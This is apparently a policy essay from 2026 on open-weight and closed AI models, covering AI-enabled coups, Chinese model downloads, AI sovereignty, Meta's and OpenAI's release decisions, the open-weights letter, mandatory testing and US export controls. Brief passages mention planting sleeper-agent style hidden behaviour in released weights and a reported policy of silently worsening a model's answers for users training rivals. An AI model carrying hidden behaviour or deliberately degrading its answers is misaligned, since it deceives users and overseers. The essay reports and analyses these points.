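At roughly the old pace of AI progress, four months separated GPT-5 from GPT-5.2, and about thirty-six months separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT. A group defending itself with GPT-2 against someone with ChatGPT would hardly have been using AI at all.

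Open developers might also speed up their research by using their own models, but they have fewer chips than closed labs. Those labs' unreleased models widen the gap, and anyone planning to misuse such a model would have no reason to release it.

The need for chips also limits how far openness can spread power. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS. At one byte per weight, they fill 2,800 gigabytes, the entire memory of 35 H100 chips, which leaves no room for the user's input. At the early-2025 price of $25,000 each, those chips cost $875,000. A large newspaper or a political party could raise the money. But Davidson and colleagues think a leading company could afford to run millions of human-level AI workers by 2030. An opponent with an equally good model and a few dozen chips would have far fewer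 AI workers. A government trying to hold on to power could also order data centres to stop renting chips to its opponents.

Open weights that trail the frontier by months are therefore a poor defence against a sudden takeover. They could be more useful against a slow one, in which a leader spends years replacing officials, weakening courts and rewriting election rules. An opposition party could use a slightly older model to read every new regulation, and a court could use one to check the government's figures, without needing any company's permission. Defenders could also use such a model to secure the systems that a hacker would need to control. All of these uses depend on progress being slow enough that a slightly older model is still good.

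### Who can refuse?

A closed developer can refuse a government's demands. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is standing up to the US Department of War* describes a dispute in which the department pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic, which had a contract worth up to $200 million, refused. More than 300 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their companies to refuse too. The department replied that it would follow the law but would not bend to the whims of one for-profit company.

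Both objections have some force. It is uncomfortable for a private company to decide how an elected government may defend the country, and for a government to get unlimited surveillance by signing a contract. With open weights, the government wins the dispute, because it can run a downloaded model for any purpose without the developer's consent. Citizens can download the same model, but they don't have the government's cameras, police records or data centres, so some of the power that openness takes from the lab goes to the state.

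In his summer 2026 essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, worries more about the labs. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, but he thinks the response to those dangers is creating a "permissioned frontier", where a handful of companies decide who may do advanced research. His example is an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects to the company's assumption that the decision was its own to make.

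Konwinski compares AI with the early internet, which stayed open because a few people chose to build it on protocols that anyone could use. He adds that aviation and medicine became safer because outsiders could find mistakes. The internet comparison is weak on cost, since a student could write web software on an ordinary computer, while a new frontier model costs billions. Konwinski knows this, and he wants a "research commons" in which universities, companies and governments share frontier-scale computing and access to the best models, rather than unconditional openness. He concedes that the commons would have less money than the largest labs. It would also still have to decide who gets to use a dangerous model, though more people would have a say in that decision.

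In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (June 2026), Asawa and Gonzalez reject the choice between trusting a few labs and releasing powerful models without controls. They argue that open weights alone cannot both keep AI safe and limit the labs' power. Weaker open models avoid the safety problem but leave the labs' power in place. Open models as strong as the frontier would challenge that power, but nobody can make their safeguards last, and Asawa and Gonzalez doubt that regulators would allow the release.

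Much of Asawa and Gonzalez's concern is about who has expert knowledge. Independent scientists understood enough nuclear physics to warn the public and argue with governments, even while the weapons programmes were secret. With AI, nearly all the people who understand the strongest systems work for the companies that own them, so legislators have to take advice from the businesses they want to regulate. Asawa and Gonzalez want public-interest institutions that do frontier research, train independent experts and have access to models under rules the labs don't control.

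Their argument against weaker open models goes a little too far. Such models don't end the labs' power, but they limit one use of it, because a customer cut off by a lab can use an open model instead. The institutions they propose would deal with more of the problem but would need a great deal of money for a long time. The two acknowledge that some of today's labs began with similar aims and then became commercial because they couldn't pay for the research. They hope that permanent support from governments, companies and philanthropists would keep that from happening again, but their proposal is still only an outline.

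### An authoritarian state's lead

In a July 2026 post on the Anthropic website, Amodei wrote that his main concern is authoritarian governments building stronger models than the United States has. They could use these models to gain permanent military superiority or to repress their own people more deeply. He considers it "irrelevant" whether those governments release the weights, and thinks the most dangerous model might be one that Chinese developers train in secret and give only to the army and the security ministry.

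He is right that neither publishing weights nor banning published ones would do anything about a secret military model. His main remedy is to stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling. He argues that China can't build stronger models than the United States without American chips.

A Just Security article from August 2026 disputes this, arguing that export controls can delay competitors but can no longer determine who leads, because open releases, fine-tuning communities and developers on every continent spread new ideas too widely. Chinese models are only a few months behind despite the controls, which supports this view. Amodei would reply that distillation partly explains why the gap is so small, and that Chinese models are still behind. Chips also limit how many copies of a model an army or a police force can run, so controls could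 matter even if Chinese models became just as good.

Amodei's concern is in tension with the one about coups. A large American lead would protect the country from a foreign government, but it would also give a few American executives and officials abilities that nobody else could match. Davidson and colleagues think the leaders of frontier AI projects and heads of state pose the greatest risk of a coup, including in democracies. The mandatory safety tests that Amodei supports can show whether a model would help with a cyberattack, but not who inside the company is giving it orders.

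### Whose open models do people use?

China leads in open models by a wide margin. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, followed about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face and added up the downloads by the home country or region of each developer:

| Developer's home | Downloads by March 2025 | Downloads by March 2026 | Share in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion | 56% |
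| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 35% |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 8% |

China overtook the United States in model downloads in summer 2025. Alibaba's Qwen models account for 942 million downloads, more than four-fifths of the Chinese total. By February 2026, 70% of newly published adaptations of the models in the study were based on a Chinese model. On OpenRouter, Chinese models' share of tokens among leading open models rose from 2.8% to more than 70% in fourteen months. The USCC describes a loop in which wide use leads people to improve a model, and the improvements attract more users.

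Downloads are only a rough measure of use. A program that fetches the same model every night for testing adds a download each time, while a company that downloads a model once and serves a million customers adds only one. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights make up about three-quarters of the downloads, so we can learn little from the totals about who uses the largest ones. Lambert and Brand recorded where models come from, not where the downloaders live, so we can't tell from their data which countries have come to depend on China.

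The leading developer of open models has also changed over time. Mistral, a French company, dominated open models in late 2023, then lost its position to Meta, which lost it to Alibaba. Six months after its release, OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model had about 20 times as many downloads as the tenth-placed model of similar size had at the same age.

Download counts also leave out closed services, where American companies are strong. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) reports that three providers handle about 88% of the AI requests that US businesses send through APIs in finished products. (Its author works for Reflection, which markets itself as an open alternative.) Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, an analysis for the think tank CSIS, suggests that the American bet on frontier models may be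 losing ground to cheaper open ones. The evidence supports the narrower claim that Chinese developers have won most of the users who want to download a model, while many paying businesses still rent an American one.

### What a downloaded copy protects against

Governments outside the United States and China increasingly talk about "AI sovereignty". Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* defines it as control over how people build, use and govern AI within a country's borders, and notes that it has gone from a niche concern to a widely shared priority.

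In June 2026 the US Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's latest models because of their hacking abilities, and later removed them, as FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) recounts. Commentators in Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, think the loss of trust will be hard to repair. The Japanese lab Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and even Palantir, a US defence contractor, urged customers abroad to use open weights. Saif Khan, speaking on a panel covered in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), expected much of the world to lean towards Chinese open-weight models as a result, at least on the margin.

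A country that has downloaded a model is safe from some of these risks and remains exposed to others:

| What could go wrong | With a foreign closed service | With downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier or its government cuts off access | The service stops | The copy keeps working |
| The supplier raises its prices | The country pays or switches | No effect on a copy it runs itself |
| The country can't get enough chips | The supplier provides them | It can't run the model for many people |
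| The model has a political slant or hidden behaviour | Outsiders can't examine the weights | Experts can examine and retrain it, but may miss something |
| The developer withholds later versions | The country has only what the supplier still sells | The copy works but grows outdated |

Chips are the most immediate problem. Since 2022, countries other than the United States and China have together received only about 18% of the world's AI computing power. A health ministry that downloads Kimi K3 and runs it on rented foreign chips no longer depends on the model's developer, but it now depends on a cloud company. That is some improvement, since the ministry can move the model to another cloud. But a small model run on local machines may give it more independence than a large one run abroad.

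Bias is easier to correct when people can see it. In early 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects the original avoided, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. Subtler bias is harder to find, because the training data are usually private and nobody knows which questions to ask. A developer, or its government, could also plant a hidden behaviour like those in the sleeper-agent demonstrations. Having the weights helps researchers look for one but doesn't guarantee they will find it.

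*Towards European open digital ecosystems*, by the European think tank CFG, warns that adopting Chinese open weights uncritically would replace one dependency with another. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares China's approach with Huawei's in telecoms: give the weights away, sell everything around them, and keep the customer dependent. There are signs of this in the chip business, where Cheung and Wang note that open weights give Chinese chipmakers a model to optimise their products for. If the best free models come to run best on Chinese chips, countries that built on those models will have a reason to buy the chips too.

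But relying on a hosted service is riskier than relying on downloaded weights, because a foreign government can quickly cut off a ministry's access to the service but can't take back a file the ministry already has. Sharma's warning applies mostly to countries that take the weights together with Chinese cloud services, chips and engineers. A country with its own specialists could run a Chinese model on other hardware, retrain it, and replace it when a better one appears.

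### If the releases stop

Countries that use an open model have no right to its next version. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) attributes China's open releases to several motives, including prestige, influence abroad and a wish to undermine American labs' income. All of these motives could weaken. Influence is worth less if the model also helps foreign hackers attack China, and a developer with enough users may prefer to start charging them.

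In July 2026 Xi Jinping praised open source and called for stronger controls on AI in the same speech. In August Cheung and Wang described an emerging system of tiers, with basic models free to all, frontier models subject to security review, and the most sensitive models for domestic use only. Under such a system, other countries would keep getting models for translation and office work but lose the ones most useful for science and for defending their networks. Beijing's draft export controls followed in October. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats them as a potential shift away from China's long support for open models and as a question of AI sovereignty for other countries.

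Some national AI projects in Europe already depend on companies that release open weights. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by consensusdrift, counts six national model projects built wholly or partly on Mistral's weights, including Denmark's, Bulgaria's BgGPT and Poland's PLLuM. Others rely on Meta, which has described a recent frontier model as unsuitable for open release in its current form. If Meta keeps its future frontier models closed, many of the projects that rely on it will have to switch to another base model. They can reuse their own data and tests, but they will have to repeat much of the training.

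The old weights would still work, but they would fall behind quickly. A country that starts four months behind the frontier and gets no new models for a year ends up sixteen months behind. In hacking, sixteen months was enough to get from gpt-oss, which needed hints to make any headway on a simulated network, to GPT-6 Astra. The older models would be little help to a national cyber agency facing an attacker with GPT-6 Astra.

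## How do companies decide what to release?

A country waiting for a newer open model depends first on the company that trained it. A few executives usually decide whether to publish the weights, under a safety policy that the company wrote and can change. OpenAI and Meta have both changed their approach to releasing weights more than once, and each kept a stronger model closed when it last released an open one.

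### Who signs off

In August 2026, Meta changed how it decides what to release. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wrote that neither he nor anyone else should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence. Meta's board would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. He encouraged other labs to do something similar. But Zuckerberg holds most of the votes that elect Meta's directors, so he could replace a board that blocked a release he wanted.

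Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a group of senior staff reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or someone he appoints then decides, and a committee of the board can reverse the decision. The framework Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI leaves the developer to judge whether a model belongs in the green, yellow or red zone.

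| | Meta | OpenAI | Z.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent open release | Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | gpt-oss, August 2025 | GLM-5.3, August 2026 |
| Who decides | Management, with a review by the board | The chief executive, whom a board committee can overrule | The company |
| Test before publishing weights | Meta's own thresholds for the most severe risks | Below "High" danger even after fine-tuning for harm | Acceptable risk even if people remove the safeguards |
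| Licence | Free for many developers, with some commercial terms | Apache 2.0, a permissive licence | Security review for companies above $10 billion |

All three companies assess their own models. OpenAI's test is the easiest to check, because the company published what its staff did to make gpt-oss dangerous and how the altered model scored. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model met the thresholds for release and had extra safety training. Meta published the weights that day and promised a full evaluation report "soon". Outsiders could download the model before they could read the full evidence that it was safe, and Meta could not have recalled the downloaded copies if they had found a mistake.

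The licence then determines what people may legally do with the weights. In mid-2026, AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* described Meta's Llama as the only remaining model family with its own custom licence. By October, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Muse Spark Open all came with special conditions for some commercial users. Meta released Glimmer under a permissive licence, but it has only 30 billion weights, compared with Muse Spark Open's 816 billion. Special commercial conditions let a developer give a model to small companies and still earn something from large ones. They do less for safety, because criminals can ignore a licence.

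### OpenAI's route back to open weights

OpenAI gave safety as its reason for releasing GPT-2 in stages in 2019. It feared that people would use the largest version to mass-produce convincing fake text, and it published that version in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. In June 2020 it offered the next model, GPT-3, only through an API. It said that sales would help pay for research, that few outsiders could run such a large model, and that it could cut off customers who misused the service. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, OpenAI withheld even the model's size, citing competition as well as safety.

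DeepSeek's R1 put pressure on this policy in January 2025. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. He added that some colleagues disagreed and that changing the approach wasn't the company's highest priority. In July he postponed the promised open model for more safety tests, noting that weights can't be taken back once released. OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August, and Hugging Face's *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025) covered the release the same day. Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-5, which was stronger and closed.

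OpenAI kept GPT-3 closed but later released the weights of gpt-oss, a far more capable model, so concern about capabilities can't fully explain its decisions. OpenAI could argue that gpt-oss added little marginal risk because other open models were nearly as good by 2025. That is reasonable, but OpenAI also had a commercial motive. Developers who wanted to download a model were choosing DeepSeek's and Alibaba's, and OpenAI could win some of them back without giving away its best model.

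### Meta's two reversals

In July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1, then its strongest model, Zuckerberg published an essay defending open models. He argued that they would be safer because more people could examine them. He also acknowledged Meta's business reasons. Meta didn't make its money by selling access to models, so publishing them cost it little, and an open standard would keep it from depending on a competitor's platform as it had depended on Apple's.

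A year later Zuckerberg was more guarded. SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted him saying that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from its earlier strategy and reported that Meta's shares jumped 6%. Investors may simply have been pleased that Meta had a competitive model again. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg wrote at the time that the Muse family would include new open source models.

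He partly kept that promise. Meta released Glimmer in August and the weights of Muse Spark in October. But by then it had launched a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it kept closed, whereas in 2024 it had published its best model. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, explained that for security and performance reasons the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

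Zuckerberg's August essay makes a broader case for openness than his 2024 one, arguing that safety comes from a balance of power. In his example, if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court with a bad case, but if everyone had one, the courts would work better than they do now. He thinks the most dangerous course is for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Meta's closed model, Muse Wonder, doesn't flatly contradict this view, because Meta launched it rather than keeping it secret. But Meta has published no performance figures for Wonder, so outsiders can't tell how large a lead the company is keeping.

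Zuckerberg's essay is weakest on biology. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, and says he would change Meta's approach if harmful examples began to appear. A company can change its approach to a model on its own servers, but if the first harmful example comes from a downloaded copy, a new policy will affect only later models.

Meta's interests had also changed by 2026. Nolan (2026) suggests in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Meta was trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and to reassure investors that it could still compete. Open releases set it apart from those rivals and gave it a political argument. Zuckerberg used the essay to ask Washington to ease the rules on training data and to protect distillation, both of which would make Meta's models cheaper to build.

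Both companies became more open when competitors were gaining on them and held back the models they most wanted to sell. The evidence covers only two companies, and models also became more dangerous over the same years, which would justify some of the closing. Still, neither company made a commitment it couldn't reverse, so users can rely on weights they have already downloaded but can't be sure that the next model's weights will be released.

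### Kimi K3 and the threat of a ban

In July 2026 the release of Kimi K3 forced American companies to say publicly whether they wanted open models restricted. The Chinese open-weight model came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Five days after its debut, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, and reports followed that some officials wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) recounts that the Commerce Department had already considered adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that face trade restrictions, in 2025. American companies would have needed a licence to use those labs' models.

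Two days before the technology companies published their letter, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers in Washington about the risks of powerful open-weight models. OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness" but showed that the United States needed a national framework to evaluate new models quickly and manage their risks. The company didn't explain how the framework would work. The next day, journalists repeatedly asked Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, about a ban. Fortune (2026) reports that he made his opposition clear without stating it directly, saying that "having more models is a good thing".

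### Who signed the letter, and when?

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* came out on Friday 24 July. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared it in his first post on X. Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mistral and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign, as State of AI noted that day.

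Google and OpenAI signed the open-weights letter over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Amazon was on the list by Tuesday, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, also describes OpenAI as a later signer. The published letter now has a much longer list of signers but keeps its original date, so it looks as if everyone signed on the first day.

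| Date in 2026 | Signatories | Notable names on the list by then | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July | 25 | Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta | Lichtenberg |
| 25 and 26 July | Dozens | Google, OpenAI | Axios |
| 28 July | More than 50 | Amazon | State of AI |
| 2 August | 235 | Y Combinator, the Linux Foundation | Willison |
| 3 August | More than 270 | SpaceX, Cohere, Sakana AI | Nvidia and the other signatories |

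Anthropic never joined the letter, which concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that altered copies are hard to trace. The letter asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to base protections on "real and demonstrated harms". It welcomes testing in general terms but doesn't mention mandatory testing or a government's power to block a model.

That silence explains how OpenAI could warn policymakers about open models and then sign. Someone can oppose a ban and still want the government to evaluate the strongest models. OpenAI also had little to lose by signing, since it already offered gpt-oss and the letter didn't commit it to publishing anything else. But OpenAI's willingness to accept regulation has limits. Axios reported that it endorsed a frontier safety bill in Massachusetts that same week. The bill lacked the independent tests every six months that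 were in the version Anthropic had backed.

Most other signatories also had something to gain, because cloud companies, startups and chipmakers can all benefit when models are free. After the letter, on 27 July, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which campaigns for regulators to treat open models as defensive assets. More than 25 companies, including Thinking Machines, joined as founding members. Nvidia also said in its announcement that the world needed both closed and open models.

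Employees of rival AI companies shared a fear about the speed of the field. On 28 July, more than 1,100 people who worked at AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Willison counted 1,324 names a few days later. They included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, even though their companies had just disagreed in public about open weights.

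### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic's absence led critics to accuse it of using safety to protect its business. Axios reported that they included David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI. The business was valued at $965 billion in May, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), which also reported that the company was preparing to go public.

Amodei replied in his 27 July post for Anthropic that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would shield companies like his from competition but do nothing about misuse, because people planning attacks were unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He agreed with the letter that open weights increase competition for at least some uses.

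He wanted mandatory testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The tests would cover hacking, biological attacks and alignment, meaning whether a model reliably pursues the aims its developers intended. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He wanted the results to settle whether open weights add to the danger and whether developers can reduce it.

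The post doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails, but Amodei had answered that in June. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory third-party tests. *Anthropic CEO Says Government Should Be Able to Block New Models* (Fiegerman, 2026) reports that he also wanted governments to be able to stop the deployment of models that presented unacceptable risks. Anthropic published a legislative proposal on testing alongside the essay, according to BeInCrypto's *Dario Amodei Demands Power to Block Unsafe AI*.

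### Would mandatory testing amount to a ban?

Critics think a rule that sets the same standard for open and closed models would be harder for open ones to meet. Suppose a regulator blocks any model that would help someone break into a company's network. A closed developer can pass by showing that its filters stop such requests and that it closes suspicious accounts. An open developer can't rely on either safeguard once the weights are public. Its model would fail where an equally capable closed model passed, and it would have no known way to fix that.

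Sacks called this kind of scrutiny potential regulatory capture, in which rules written for safety protect the largest companies. In August he accused Amodei of wanting "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American motor vehicle offices known for their queues. Fortune (2026) replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

Amodei responds to the charge that testing is a hidden ban on open models by arguing that it would leave most of them alone. If a powerful open model failed where a closed one passed because nobody could keep the open model's safeguards in place, the difference in results would reflect a real difference in risk. Mishcon de Reya similarly argues that rules should depend more on a model's capability, its risk and the controls anyone can enforce than on whether it is open.

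Both sides are partly right, and how far depends on where the regulator sets the threshold. Amodei's post gives no figure for "sufficiently capable", but Anthropic judged in May that no company had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Claude Mythos Preview to the public. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched the later Mythos 5 in AISI's hacking tests. A regulator who applied Anthropic's judgement would probably have blocked the release of Kimi's weights, while a small model such as Glimmer would presumably have been exempt. For the strongest open models, mandatory testing could therefore well amount to a ban until someone finds safeguards that last or society becomes better defended.

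The ban would be seriously incomplete, however, because an American regulator can't stop a company in Beijing from publishing. American open developers might have to wait while Moonshot released an equally dangerous model, and the public would be no safer. This is a better objection than the comparison with motor vehicle offices. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and hopes that China would cooperate at least on biological weapons because it is also at risk.

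Zuckerberg proposed an alternative two weeks later. Labs would give the government unfinished versions of new models during training, along with technical staff, so that officials could start repairing critical systems before the release. There would be no fixed review period, because he thinks the United States could lose its lead if a release were delayed by even a month. Early access would give defenders some extra time. But Zuckerberg doesn't propose letting the government block a release, so his plan would help little against a danger that defenders can't fix in a few months.

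### Who else can stop a release?

A developer that decides to publish a model still needs other companies to help it reach many users. Meta offered Muse Spark Open for download through Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, and made it available through seven services that run it for customers, so no single company could have blocked it. A model that companies were less willing to distribute would have fewer channels. If the large clouds refused to host a model the size of Kimi K3, most organisations would have no practical way to run it, even though they could still download it for free.

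Model repositories have occasionally refused to distribute models. In 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a notoriously abusive web forum. People who had already downloaded it kept their copies. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models designed to depict real people, after pressure from its payment processors. Such decisions make a harmful model harder for casual users to find, which matters most for abuse that depends on easy access.

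Investors have influence over a developer, but they don't always use it or get their way. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor, rents it computing power and makes some of the chips it trains on. Amazon signed the July letter, but Anthropic didn't. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls the vote, so other shareholders can sell their shares but can't overrule him.

A chip supplier has the most influence before a model exists, because a lab can't train one without chips. Once the weights are public, the supplier can only make the model easier or harder to run. Meta adapted Muse Spark Open to chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia. Nvidia's influence over training may also be weakening. AI Central reports that one open-weight model reached competitive results without any Nvidia hardware.

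Governments have the strongest veto, and it too works better on closed models. When the United States put export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in the summer of 2026, the company had to take them offline for nearly three weeks. It could do so because the models ran on servers it controlled. If the weights had already been public, the same order would have left every downloaded copy running.

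## What have governments opened, closed or left alone?

The United States, the European Union and China all allow companies to publish model weights. The most forceful action any of them has taken against a leading AI model was the shutdown of Fable and Mythos, which are both closed models. The United States has mainly tried to control chips. The European Union sets extra requirements for models trained with a great deal of computing power. China has let its companies publish weights but is drafting rules that could stop them.

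### Washington's early support for open weights

In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy, whether the government should restrict open weights. In its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence and to build the expertise to act if the risks grew. The advice is now mostly of historical interest because President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and today's open models are far more capable than those of 2024.

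In January 2025, Biden's Commerce Department also extended export controls to model weights. Export controls are federal rules on moving goods, services, technology and information across borders (Cremean, 2026). The rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but exempted models whose weights were already public. In *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access*, the law firm Gibson Dunn said companies should prepare for the rule because it expected enough of it to survive the change of president. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025.

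The White House's official policy is still *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025. The plan lets developers choose between open and closed release and commits the government to creating a "supportive environment" for open models. Its practical proposals are mostly about access to computing power, such as helping startups and universities get time on large clusters without long contracts. It does not require a model to pass any test before a company publishes the weights.

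### The order against Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers, including Americans (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

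The order covered foreigners inside the United States because export law can treat giving them controlled technology as an export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that this rule could also apply to Anthropic's customers. A company might have connected Fable to an internal tool that a foreign employee used, or to software that sent requests to the model automatically. Even if Anthropic had blocked foreign accounts, its customers would have had to find and control all these connections.

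Egan (2026), a former State Department legal adviser, called the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Export law developed around things that cross a border, such as a machine or a blueprint, but Fable's weights stayed on servers Anthropic controlled, and customers received only answers. If receiving answers counts as an export, the government could require a licence for many online services. Otherwise, the Commerce Department may have lacked the power to issue the order.

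The episode ended without settling that question. Anthropic announced on 30 June that it was restoring access to Fable worldwide, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change (Fortune, 2026). Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company for two weeks to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. He may have meant security, but the word could also cover the model's political opinions.

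OpenAI delayed the broad launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. On 26 June, it gave the model to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned to release it to everyone that day. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to a licensing system that Congress never authorised. The centre, a left-leaning advocacy group and persistent critic of Trump, concedes that another administration might also have acted against Mythos. Its stronger objection is to the secrecy. Without a published standard, a president could approve one company's model and delay a competitor's, or give a favoured political party early access.

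### A voluntary review with an exemption

Ten days before the Fable order, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that seemed to rule out compulsory approval. It directs several agencies to design a voluntary review for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of hacking ability. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners. Officials and the developer choose those partners together, so that organizations such as hospitals, banks and utilities can start repairing their systems.

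The order states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance for developing, publishing or distributing AI models. The Center for American Progress calls the action against Anthropic a stark contradiction of that promise, but the Commerce Department used export powers it already had, so the action did not strictly contradict it. Still, a company that saw what happened to Anthropic would have had good reason to cooperate with a voluntary review.

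The executive order does not distinguish between open and closed models. The exemption for open models comes from the detailed framework that officials finished in August, which the White House has kept private. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework includes an explicit statement that it should not be read as restricting open models after their release. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) also reported that American open-weight models were exempt. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models were covered among the things outsiders didn't know.

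The wording that Axios reported, a promise not to restrict a model after its release, leaves unclear whether the government expects to see the model beforehand. An early look would be especially useful for an open model, because the developer can't withdraw the weights if officials later find a problem. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that banning open models is a terrible idea, but that their developers shouldn't be excused from reducing foreseeable risks.

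### No ban on Chinese models

The administration debated action against Chinese open models for more than a year and has so far restricted little outside government. In June, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than a hundred other companies to the Entity List, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. After Kimi K3 appeared in July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) said Washington seemed certain to list some Chinese companies. By mid-October, Washington had listed no open-weight developer over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026).

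Officials considered other measures, including a draft order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Axios also describes a proposed government warning against using the models. Congress has restricted only government purchases. Sharma notes that a December 2025 defence law gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems, and that other restrictions cover federal contracts and state-owned devices.

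Use of Chinese models has continued even inside the government. Reuters found in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to let people search proposed regulations.

The latest idea is to make US companies disclose on their websites any use of Chinese models. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report from 20 November, cites three people who said that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed it. The aim would be to discourage use without a new restriction that might anger industry or Beijing. It wasn't clear whether the idea had much support.

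### California and New York

American states have gone further than the federal government in writing public rules for frontier developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, explain how they assessed it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days.

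The law treats open and closed models alike. It counts giving others a copy to modify as deployment, so publishing weights triggers the same disclosures as launching a paid service. Companies must describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft, but they can choose to release them and don't need approval first. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

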